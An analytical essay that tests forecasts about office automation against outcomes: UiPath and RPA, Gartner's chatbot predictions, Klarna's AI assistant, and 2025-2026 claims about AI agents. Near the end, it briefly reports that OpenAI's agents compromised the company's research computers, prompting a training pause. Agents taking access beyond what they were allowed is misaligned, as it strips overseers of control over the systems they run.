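In Deloitte's 2017 survey, respondents expected robots to provide 20% of their staff capacity on average. Those already using robots at scale, about 13 of the 424 organizations (3%), expected 52%. In 2019, executives expected automation to add 27% to their workforce's capacity by 2022, which Deloitte translated into 2.4 million extra full-time employees. In the 2020 survey, companies beyond the pilot stage reported a gain of 12% since they had begun. They still had two years left, but they were also the companies doing best, so the average across all companies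 was presumably lower.

Automation can free up staff time without reducing the number of jobs. EY noticed that when a robot took over a task, the staff "quickly 'drift off'" to other work, often giving better service or doing something more interesting, unless managers deliberately reorganized. EY listed this among the common mistakes because the planned savings didn't appear, though to the staff it looks like a success. This drift explains how a company can report large savings in hours without any change in its payroll.

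Vendors and customers described the aim differently. Dines told Fortune that automation would "enhance" office workers, not displace them (*UiPath CEO*, 2021). In the same year, more than a quarter of Omdia's respondents named staff reduction among their top three goals. Deloitte has also forecast that 35% of UK jobs were "at risk" of automation within 10 to 20 years. The 2017 report repeats this forecast, so the period has barely begun to end. The forecast is also hard to check because a job can be at risk without ever disappearing.

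### UiPath's revenue and its price

UiPath began in Bucharest in 2005 and was a small company for years. By Gartner's count, its revenue rose from $15.7 million in 2017 to $114.8 million in 2018, moving it from fifth place in the market to first. It went public on 21 April 2021, according to *Daniel Dines*, UiPath's news page about its founder.

Investors expected the RPA market to grow much larger. iTnews reports that UiPath and its two main competitors, Automation Anywhere and Blue Prism, were together worth more than $40 billion at their peaks. That was about 17 times the 2021 revenue of the entire RPA software market, which Gartner put at $2.4 billion. By 2022 UiPath had lost about two-thirds of its peak value, and Blue Prism had sold itself for half of its peak.

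UiPath's revenue kept growing through all this, reaching $1.611 billion in the year to January 2026. That was up 13% on the year before and about 14 times Gartner's figure for 2018. UiPath also made its first full-year profit under standard accounting rules. *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose 12% to $461 million in the latest quarter, which ended in October, with an operating profit of $80 million. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of UiPath's current subscriptions and similar contracts, stood at $1.998 billion.

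UiPath's existing customers were spending 8% more than a year earlier, which accounts for about two-thirds of its growth. In 2020, Gartner forecast that most new spending would come from large organizations buying more capacity from their existing vendor. That prediction was more modest than a robot for every person, and it describes UiPath's business in 2026 fairly well.

UiPath's shares still fell 11.2% on the evening of the results because the outlook disappointed investors, according to *Erwartungen übertroffen* (2026), a German stock market report that gives a price of about 13 times earnings. The shares had also fallen in September after UiPath beat revenue forecasts (Wheatley (2026), in *UiPath beats on revenue but its stock tanks after-hours*). Revenue growth of 12% is healthy for most companies, but it is disappointing for one that investors once priced as if nearly every office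 would use its robots. An investor in 2021 could have predicted UiPath's sales almost perfectly and still lost most of their money.

Sifted sets out the argument that AI agents such as Anthropic's will make scripted automation obsolete, because software that can read a screen and work out what to do doesn't need a script. Gartner analyst Arthur Villa wrote in 2025 that AI had introduced alternatives to RPA and that the market was at a "pivotal inflection point". Market growth fell from 18% to 9.1% the next year, which is consistent with competition from AI but also with a market that was simply maturing.

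Dines responds that companies doing high-stakes work need "exactness, governance, and trust", and that UiPath can supply them. A script that pays an invoice does the same thing every time, and an auditor can read it. UiPath now sells tools for running agents alongside scripts, and has added agents to its software-testing product. Laiye wants to go further by having agents write and maintain the scripts, which would directly address the upkeep problem. If that works, agents could improve RPA before they replace it, and forecasts about agents in companies will partly be forecasts about RPA.

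## Chatbots in customer service

While companies were using RPA scripts behind the scenes, they also used scripted chatbots to serve customers on websites, in messaging apps and on the phone. Gartner made most of the best-known forecasts about these chatbots. It also surveys thousands of customers about what happened when they needed help, so readers can compare its forecasts with its own survey results, although the two rarely measure exactly the same thing.

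### Intents and scripted replies

Before language models, chatbot designers listed the things a customer might want, called intents, and wrote a few example messages and a reply for each. The software compared each customer's message with the examples, chose the closest intent and sent its reply. Simple bots looked for keywords, and better ones used machine learning to score how well the message fitted each intent.

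An invented shoe shop might have a bot with three intents:

| Intent | Example message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Track an order | "Where is my parcel?" | Ask for the order number and look up the delivery date |
| Return an item | "I want to send these back" | Send a link to a return label |
| Query a charge | "Why did you charge me?" | Explain when the shop takes payment |

A customer writes, "I sent the shoes back three weeks ago and you still charged me." The bot scores the message at 0.48 for returning an item, 0.45 for querying a charge and 0.07 for tracking an order, so it sends a link to a return label. But the customer has already returned the shoes and wants a refund, which isn't one of the bot's categories. If every score had fallen below the minimum its designer set, the bot would have replied that it didn't understand.

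The designer can add an intent for missing refunds, but customers will describe that problem in the same words as the other two, so the bot gets harder to keep accurate as it grows. NiCE, which sells contact center software, warned buyers about this in *What Customers Really Think of Chatbots* (2021) and advised them to build a separate bot for each area. Someone also had to update the bots whenever products or promotions changed. Gartner (2022) estimated that a large, complex deployment could take several years, as staff built and adjusted the paths a conversation could follow.

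A language model writes its own replies, based on patterns learned from a vast amount of text, so it doesn't need a script for each case. The company gives it instructions, the relevant policies and the customer's record, and can connect it to programs that issue refunds or change bookings. Such a bot could look up a customer's returned shoes, find that the parcel had arrived and send the money back, even if nobody had planned for that case. It can also tell a customer about a policy that doesn't exist, which a scripted bot does only if someone wrote that policy into its script. Gartner (2026) advises companies to let the model attempt an answer only when its confidence is high, and to have traditional automation complete the transaction in the background. In that design, the model chooses which of the old scripts to run.

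A chatbot is autonomous in the conversations it finishes without human help, which contact centers call containment. Many bots only collect a name, a policy number and the reason for calling before they pass the customer to a person, who still handles the request. Gartner thought this could save up to a third of the time a call takes.

### The forecast of 85%

A brochure for a 2011 Gartner event included a forecast that by 2020 customers would manage "85% of their relationships with the enterprise without interacting with a human". It did not mention AI or chatbots. Social media was the dominant topic at Gartner's customer relationship conference that spring, as Robb (2011) reported in *Social CRM Dominates Gartner 360 CRM Conference*.

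A relationship with a company can include ordering a book, reading a bank balance or changing a password, and by 2011 many people already did these things online. If the forecast includes them, it may well have come true, but it's impossible to say because nobody counts such dealings across a whole economy.

Vendors then repeated the figure with a different meaning. In November 2017 the chief scientist of NewVoiceMedia, a contact center software company, published *8 Stats About AI in Customer Service* (Unitt, 2017), which cites Gartner as the source for "AI bots will power 85% of customer service interactions by 2020". The list also appears on the site of another vendor, Vonage, as *Eight Stats About AI in Customer Service*. In that version, the annual cost of poor service to American businesses is $75 billion instead of $62 billion, but the 85% is the same.

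Some people quoted the forecast's original wording but still took it to be about AI. A 2018 post by the consultancy Digital Leadership Associates gives the 2011 forecast correctly, then looks for signs of it coming true in chatbots, robots and voice assistants. Its evidence includes the writer's 81-year-old mother, who is happy using Facebook Messenger, an app that most people use to talk to other people. In May 2021, NiCE wrote that Gartner "predicts" 85% of customer interactions will happen without humans in 2021. The forecast was ten years old by then, and its target date had passed.

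As a claim about customer service, the forecast was far too high. Gartner (2019) found that only 9% of customers resolved their issues completely through self-service, which covers help pages and apps as well as chatbots. Gartner (2020) surveyed more than 6,000 customers and put the figure at 13%, less than a sixth of the forecast. The rest dealt with a service representative at some point. Gartner (2024) found that the figure was 14% in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, and only 36% even for problems that customers described as very simple.

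A manager who believed the vendors' version would have got the budget badly wrong. Gartner put the average cost of a live contact at $8.01 and of a self-service one at about $0.10. Suppose that every customer tries self-service first and that those who fail then phone:

- If 85% succeed, the average cost is $0.10 + 0.15 × $8.01 = $1.30.
- If 13% succeed, the average cost is $0.10 + 0.87 × $8.01 = $7.07.

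The manager would expect to save 84% of the cost of answering every call and would actually save 12%.

### Bots on Messenger

Much of the enthusiasm for chatbots dates from 2016, when Facebook opened Messenger to companies' bots and Microsoft promoted bots to its developers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told them that "bots are the new apps" and that people would be talking to digital assistants in the years to come. Facebook pitched businesses on its reach, with two billion people using its apps. Neither company gave a checkable quantity or date.

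Facebook's own assistant in Messenger, M, had a reported failure rate of 70%, according to The Register's *Low AI rollout caused by dumb, fashion-victim management* (2018). Facebook began describing M as an experiment and closed it in January 2018.

A month later, Gartner (2018) forecast that 20% of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019, and noted that brands were investing in reaching customers through Messenger and WeChat, its Chinese counterpart. Abandoned apps are hard to count, but apps are plainly still the usual way to deal with a bank or an airline on a phone.

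The Register reported that bots worked well in place of recorded phone menus, because they could pick up enough context to send customers to the right department. It noted that this replaced one technology with another, so it didn't remove any staff. The trade site No Jitter also compared bots to the phone menus of the 1990s, and predicted that in 2020 companies would keep using bots for simple requests but would not abandon human agents for them. Gartner's surveys support this prediction, which was cautious and included no figure.

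### Smaller numbers and later dates

Gartner (2015) estimated that nearly 60% of customer service interactions needed a person in 2014, and expected only a third to need one by 2017.

No count for 2017 uses the same definition, but Gartner reported in 2019 that the volume of live calls wasn't falling. If 60 of every 100 contacts were live in 2014 and that number stayed the same, live contacts could shrink to a third of the total only if the other 40 grew to 120. That could have happened if every visit to a help page counts as an interaction, but it would mean that customers were clicking more without making fewer phone calls.

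In February 2018, Gartner forecast that 25% of customer service operations would have chatbots or virtual customer assistants (its term for the more capable kind) working across their channels by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. The closest check is a survey Gartner (2022) ran in January and February 2022, in which 54% of respondents were using some form of chatbot. With only 50 respondents, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 40% and 68%, but even the low end is well above 25%.

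Whether Gartner's 2018 forecast came true, or was even too low, depends on what counts as adoption. Gartner also reported in that announcement that more than half of organizations had already invested in virtual assistants for customer service. If any investment counts, the forecast had come true before Gartner made it. If only bots that work across all of a company's channels count, nobody has published the figure. A few months later, Gartner told The Register that only 4% of the chief information officers it polled had deployed any AI, including chatbots.

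Forecasts of how much work the bots would do are easier to check. In 2018 Gartner expected AI agents to handle 20% of customer service interactions by 2020. A later forecast was 15% by 2021, which TechTarget's *How artificial intelligence in customer service improves CX* quotes as 400% higher than in 2017. A 2020 marketing page from Bitpipe words this forecast as "handled completely by AI", which is a stricter test. In August 2022 Gartner estimated that companies automated 1.6% of contact center interactions with AI.

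| Gartner's forecast | Due | Nearest measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of customers' dealings with a company without a human | 2020 | 13% of customers resolved an issue in self-service, 2020 | 0.15 |
| Two-thirds of service interactions without a human | 2017 | No comparable count | Unknown |
| 25% of service operations with chatbots across channels | 2020 | 54% had some kind of chatbot, early 2022 | 2.2 |
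| 20% of interactions handled by AI | 2020 | 1.6%, 2022 | 0.08 |
| 15% of interactions handled by AI | 2021 | 1.6%, 2022 | 0.11 |

If 15% was 400% more than the 2017 level, that level was 3%. Gartner's 2022 estimate of actual use was lower than that. Customers are very unlikely to have used bots less in 2022 than in 2017, so Gartner was probably counting something narrower by 2022, or had set the 2017 figure too high.

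The table also shows that companies installed chatbots at least as fast as Gartner expected, but the bots did about a tenth of the work. Gartner (2023) surveyed 497 customers in the winter of 2022–23 and found that 8% had used a chatbot in their latest service interaction. Chatbot users resolved 58% of their returns and cancellations but only 17% of their billing disputes. Customers couldn't tell which problems suited a chatbot, since they were only 2% more likely to try one for a return than for a dispute. Only 25% of chatbot users said they would use it again.

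### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, three months after Gartner's 1.6% estimate. Gartner had just forecast "measured adoption" of conversational AI in contact centers over the next two years, because building it was expensive. It estimated that integration would cost $1,000 to $1,500 per agent, and expected centers with 2,500 or more agents to adopt it first because they had the budget.

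Measured adoption may overstate customers' use of companies' own chatbots. Gartner (2026) reports that only 7% of the 3,566 customers it surveyed in February and March 2026 had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest service interaction. It describes use of company chatbots as statistically unchanged since 2022.

In 2026, customers were about three times as likely to have used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot for their problem as the company's own chatbot, which suggests that around a fifth of them had used a general tool. That use had nearly doubled in a year. Gartner's forecasts between 2011 and 2022 were about what companies would automate, but these customers used AI without the company having to approve a project or pay for integration.

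If a customer's own AI counts, the forecast of 15% by 2021 came true by early 2026, about four years late. This count is generous, because someone who asks ChatGPT how to dispute a bill usually still has to file the dispute. Gartner found that customers return to the company to make a transaction, see their account details or resolve a complicated problem. But the forecasters of 2018 had no category for customers' own AI, and someone who counted only company chatbots would conclude that AI had barely affected customer service.

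The 2026 survey also suggests that people's stated willingness to use chatbots is a poor guide to whether they will. It found that 49% of customers were willing in principle to deal with a company's chatbot, seven times as many as had used one. Companies that bought chatbots because of such answers made the same mistake as anyone who believed the RPA buyers who told Omdia that they would all adopt within two years. Only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after one bad experience, and Gartner points out that this holds back use even as the bots improve.

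### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, is the best-known case of a company handing customer service to a language model. In February 2024, a month after it launched an assistant built with OpenAI, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, with the same customer satisfaction and 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

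Klarna's figure of 700 agents isn't obviously too high. It works out at about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent, or 150 per working day. An agent who gave each customer 11 undivided minutes could deal with only 44 in eight hours, and at that rate the assistant was replacing more than 2,000 people. Klarna must have assumed that its agents handle several chats at once, or that many of the questions were trivial. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its co-founder and chief executive, has since told an interviewer that customers often asked things like "Hey, did I pay Klarna?"

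Customers were sometimes satisfied even when the assistant hadn't solved their problem. Fortune (2025) quotes a user who praised it for reciting the documentation accurately and passing him on to a person quickly. He described it as basically a filter in front of customer support.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that he had taken cost-cutting too far and that customers should always be able to speak to a real person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that Klarna was planning a recruitment drive, and the story spread that the company had replaced its staff with AI and regretted it. The recruitment had begun with two people, who worked remotely and chose their own hours, at rates starting at 400 kronor (about $41). Siemiatkowski wanted to expand this group until it replaced the "few thousand" agents that Klarna still employed through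 other companies.

A year after the assistant took over two-thirds of the chats, Klarna still had several times as many human agents as the assistant had replaced. The new hires were meant to take over from the remaining contractors, while the assistant kept its share of the work. Siemiatkowski said this within two weeks, as March (2025) explains in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

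In November 2025 Klarna told investors that its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. The assistant had been doing the work of 700 agents after its first month, so the figure grew 22% over the next 21 months. If the $60 million covers the whole period since the launch, Klarna was saving about $33 million a year, somewhat less than the $40 million it had forecast for 2024. If it covers a single year, the forecast was too low.

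Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job. Customer Experience Dive reported that Klarna had laid off workers in 2024, and quoted Forrester analyst Kate Leggett, who thought the company had "overpivoted" to AI. Siemiatkowski later told the publication that nobody lost their job, and that Klarna had only stopped using outsourced agents, whose employers moved them to other clients. Klarna didn't employ these agents, so he may not be in a good position to know. Computer Weekly reported that Klarna's own workforce shrank from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between 2022 and 2025 while quarterly revenue more than doubled. Most of the reduction came, across all departments, from not replacing people who left.

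Klarna's latest position is that the assistant takes simple questions and a person is available to customers who want one. In Gartner's 2026 survey, 87% of customers said a similar option to reach a human agent was essential whenever a company uses generative AI.

### Call center jobs and the $80 billion

In August 2022, Gartner predicted that conversational AI would cut contact center labor costs by $80 billion in 2026, a forecast that comes due this month. Gartner estimated that there were 17 million contact center agents worldwide, and it expected companies to automate 10% of agent interactions by 2026, up from 1.6%. The automated share would have had to grow by about 58% a year.

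The one-in-ten part of Gartner's forecast looks like a near miss at best. Only 7% of customers used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest interaction, which falls short of one in ten even if every use counts as automation. Many of those customers went on to speak to a person, so the true share is probably lower. But callers may not notice or remember a bot that only took their policy number, and Gartner's forecast included that kind of partial automation.

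The predicted $80 billion saving is harder to check, because nobody totals the spending that contact centers avoided. Employment figures allow a rough test. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found global employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Applied to Gartner's figure of 17 million agents, that is about 900,000 jobs. To save $80 billion, each lost job would have to have cost $89,000 a year, which is far too much for an industry that hires so heavily in the Philippines and India.

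This may be a little unfair to Gartner, because call center employment might have kept growing without AI. If it would have grown by 2% a year (an invented rate), the gap between the jobs that exist and those that would have existed is about 1.9 million, and the cost per job falls to around $43,000. Even then, the forecast holds only if AI is the sole cause of the decline and the average agent earns something like a rich country's wage. Savings on this scale are also hard to reconcile with Gartner's early 2026 survey of business leaders. Only 24% of service leaders could show a positive financial return across their uses of AI, although they had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into it, more than any of the other nine business functions.

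If Revelio's figure is right, it is surprising given the flat use of company chatbots. Customers may be settling more questions with ChatGPT before they call, or AI may be helping each agent handle more calls. Some companies may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work. A worldwide total can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out causes unrelated to AI.

The Philippine industry, by contrast, says it added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). The industry has reason to sound confident about itself, but both figures can be right, since employment can grow in one country while the world total falls. Gartner (2025) has also become more cautious about predicting job losses, and expects half of the organizations that planned large AI-driven cuts in service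 staff to drop those plans by 2027.

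## AI agents: the predictions for 2025 and 2026

A customer service bot that finds a returned parcel and sends the refund by itself is a simple AI agent. At the start of 2025, the heads of several AI companies were predicting much more capable agents that would run errands on the web, write nearly all software and work for companies much as employees do. All the forecasts covered here had deadlines of December 2026 or earlier. Most are available in the executives' own words, which often differ from newspaper reports.

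### Model, tools and a loop

An agent combines a language model, a set of tools and an ordinary program that connects the two. The tools are actions that the program can carry out for the model, such as searching the web, clicking on a page, opening a file or running a piece of code. The user sets a goal, and then a cycle repeats:

1. The program sends the model the goal, the list of tools and a record of everything so far.
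2. The model replies with the next action.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the record.

The cycle ends when the model replies that the task is finished, or when the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for four near the office at seven on Friday. The agent searches for restaurants, opens the first one's booking page and finds that seven o'clock is full but half past eight is free. It might take the later table, try the next restaurant or ask the user, even though nobody has written a rule for this situation. An RPA script would have needed a step for it in advance. Fortune (2025) explained the appeal of agents in similar terms, as a more flexible kind of automation than RPA.

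This freedom lets one mistake lead to others. If the agent books the 8:30 table without asking, the software doesn't crash, and the agent goes on to add the dinner to four people's calendars, so those entries are wrong too.

### Small errors over a long task

Suppose that an agent has the same chance of getting each step right, and that one mistake spoils the whole task. Then:

- chance of success = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

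An agent that gets 98% of its steps right fails nearly two times out of three on a 50-step task, because its chance of success is 0.98^50, or 0.36.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

The same arithmetic shows how agents can improve abruptly. An agent with a 2% error rate has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, and one with a 1% error rate has an even chance at about 69. A one-point gain on a test of single steps, from 98% to 99%, therefore roughly doubles the length of the jobs a model can do.

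Checking the work helps even more. If an agent with a 2% error rate per step notices and undoes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and its chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 36% to 90%. Such checks are easy in programming, because code that doesn't work often fails with an error message and programmers already write automatic tests. A restaurant's website, by contrast, will accept a booking for the wrong Friday without showing an error.

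People can also do the checking. If someone checks the agent's work after step 25 and corrects every error, only the remaining 25 steps can cause it to fail, and its chance of success is 60%. An agent's success rate with human help is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform alone.

The formula is crude, since real tasks tend to have a few hard steps and many easy ones, and many mistakes are harmless. Still, City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* lists mistakes that compound over time among the reasons companies hesitated to give agents access to their systems.

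### Joining the workforce

The best-known forecast comes from OpenAI's chief executive. In *Reflections*, a January 2025 blog post, Altman (2025) wrote that people "may see the first AI agents" taking jobs in companies that year, and that these agents could "materially change" what the companies produce.

The first half of the prediction could hardly be proved wrong, because it is qualified by "may" and "the first" agents could mean a handful at one company. The second half doesn't include a quantity either, but surveys and company results give some idea of how it turned out.

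Altman's forecast came true for some software teams but not for companies in general. The best evidence for it comes from Meta, whose finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the heaviest users had increased theirs by 80% in a year (Axios, *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce*, 2026). Meta was measuring itself, but most managers would call a 30% gain material. Broader evidence against the forecast comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

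City AM reported that Sam Altman had predicted agents "would completely upturn the workplace" before the end of 2025, and correctly pointed out that they hadn't. That forecast was much bolder than the one Altman wrote.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more definite. He said at Davos on 21 January 2025 that he thought this was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). The phrase "year of AI agents" is from the headline. His examples were filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he said there was "no question" that OpenAI would be able to do it.

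Two days later OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. It could fill out forms, order products and make reservations, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025). Weil's remark correctly predicted a product launch, but he ran the company's products and must have known that Operator was coming, so the prediction took little foresight.

The forecast did much worse as a prediction that people would hand over their errands. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) noted at the launch that every demonstration showed something already easy to do without an agent. Weil repeated his forecast in Las Vegas that March, seven weeks after Operator's release (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025)). In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg was still describing agents that work around the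 clock on personal goals as something Meta would have "soon". He said that coding was the first field where agents had really taken off, because engineers are willing to spend time making them work, and that billions of ordinary people would need a product that works out of the box (Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026)). Zuckerberg wants to sell such a product, so he has a reason to describe the market as still open, but nothing in that year's surveys contradicts him.

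### Newport's verdict

A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this had happened. He thought the optimism had been reasonable. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, had become very good at multi-step programming jobs, and it seemed natural that the skill would carry over to other work, but it didn't. Newport's example is a later OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

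Newport also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who complained of "overpredictions" in the industry and thought "Decade of the Agent" was a more accurate label. Newport concluded that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that the industry had promised for 2025.

This was a fair verdict on 2025 for errands and general office work. McKinsey's survey that year found that 62% of firms were experimenting with agents but, as City AM reports, no more than 10% were scaling them up in any single business function. Newport went too far in writing that none of it had happened, because programmers' output is part of what companies produce. Meta reported its 30% figure for that output three weeks later.

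In 2026 the exception that Newport had made for coding grew much larger, and the rest of office work moved far more slowly.

### Who writes the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was asked about jobs. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or between June and September 2025, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

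He didn't say whose code he meant, but he probably meant everyone's. The forecast implied a very steep increase. Google's chief executive said in 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*), and Google was not a typical employer.

The press again changed the wording. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei correctly that week, but a photo caption dropped his "may" and had him saying that AI would be writing all code within a year. Ten months later, Fortune (2026) recalled the forecast as "up to 90%" in six to nine months, which added three months to his timeline and made the target easier to meet.

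Fortune's verdict was mixed even with the easier target. It called the forecast "largely true" of Anthropic, which had just announced that Claude wrote almost all of a new product called Claude Cowork. At most other businesses, AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code, less than half the share Amodei had forecast. That share had been close to zero three years earlier, so Amodei was right that it would rise but greatly overestimated how fast.

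Fortune's only evidence for Anthropic was that single product, so the verdict is rough. If it is right, the forecast came true for Anthropic's own code less than five months late. For everyone else's code, it had plainly failed by January 2026.

An AI could also write most of a company's code without the engineers writing any less. If every engineer wrote as much as before and the AI added nine times as much, the AI's share would be 90%. Amodei's forecast was about who writes the code, but for people worried about their jobs, how much of the whole job an AI can do matters more.

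In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he had expected three years earlier, give or take "a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction that code took. That margin is impressive for a long-run trend, but it is two to eight times as long as a forecast of three to six months.

### Zuckerberg's engineers

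In January 2025 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code. Nolan reports that Zuckerberg announced plans later that month for an "AI engineer" to contribute to Meta's research. In April he predicted that AI would write most of the code within 12 to 18 months, or by October 2026 at the latest.

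Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) accused him of moving the goalposts. That is a little unfair, because his first forecast was about what an AI could do and his second was about how much of the work it would do. A company can have a very good coding agent for years before agents write most of its code.

Nobody can date the arrival of an AI mid-level engineer, because there is no agreed test for one. By late 2025 the best coding agents could probably do much of the job's code-writing, the only part Zuckerberg mentioned, but mid-level engineers also do much else. The April forecast gives a measurable quantity, "most" of the code, but Meta gave investors a figure for output per engineer, which doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. A similar forecast for Anthropic would have come true by its deadline.

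In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, more than a tenth of its workforce. The cuts do not by themselves show that AI engineers were replacing human ones, because Meta had another good reason to save on salaries. It spent $31.1 billion on servers, data centers and other capital costs in the second quarter and had only $784 million of free cash flow left. Its bill for using other companies' AI models also grew that quarter.

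### The research intern

OpenAI's goal for September 2026 is the only one of these forecasts whose maker later published detailed evidence about it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said on an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September.

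On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had succeeded. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's statement on the livestream did not define the term. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had reached the goal "according to its own metrics".

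Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported that fewer people came, and one team stopped holding them.

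An agent can run for hours without doing useful work, so success rates matter more than running time. OpenAI had an AI system sort its researchers' requests into successes and failures, leaving out the uncertain ones. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and difficult tasks. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

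An intern has a supervisor, so these interventions don't disqualify the system under OpenAI's definition, but they do mean it isn't yet autonomous on most tasks that take a person more than half a day. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Success rates also don't measure what agents do besides the task. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research computers. The company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks.

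With those reservations, the forecast came true on time. It was easier to meet than most because the company set the goal for itself, looked less than a year ahead and decided what counted as success.

### Ordinary firms

By August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a 250-day working year, roughly the cost of a second salary. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Few other employers would pay for this. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that operating costs were already limiting AI use at about 20% of organizations.

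There is no single measure of how many firms use agents. The US Census Bureau's regular survey covers AI of any kind, so its figure is a rough ceiling on agent use. TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, gives that figure as just over 21% of American businesses for the second quarter of 2026.

Surveys of executives produce much larger numbers. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI at their companies (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). The outsourcing company Genpact ran another survey (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

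| 2026 survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genpact | Agents in production | 79% |
| IBM | Agents that act across workflows | 48% |
| McKinsey, firms with revenue over $1 billion | Scaling up agents | 40% |
| McKinsey, smaller firms | Scaling up agents | 22% |
| McKinsey, all firms | Scaling up coding agents | about 20% |
| Genpact | Agents in broad, consistent use | 20% |
| US Census Bureau, all firms | Any AI | just over 21% |

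In Genpact's survey, four in five respondents had an agent running somewhere and one in five used agents widely, so the reported adoption rate depends greatly on the question. IBM and Genpact both sell AI services, and people in charge of AI are an unusual group to survey about it.

McKinsey also sells help with AI, but it asked about agents two years in a row, so its figures show a trend. The share of firms scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% among large firms and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Coding agents alone had reached about 20% of firms by the second year. A year earlier, no business function had been above 10% for agents of any kind. The two questions may not match exactly, but the answers suggest that programming pulled ahead of the other functions.

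Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents also said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. This is awkward for companies that sell both software and agents, and none of the forecasts above mentioned it.

Elsewhere in the office, AI use has spread but has been shallow. In Britain, the share of businesses using any AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). The government surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms that use AI use it in three or fewer parts of the business. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives reported using AI themselves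 for an average of an hour and a half a week.

The gains have stayed mostly with individuals. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, while 37% could attribute any operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. Companies also have reasons to hold agents back even when they work, and 75% of IBM's executives reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed a planned use of AI.

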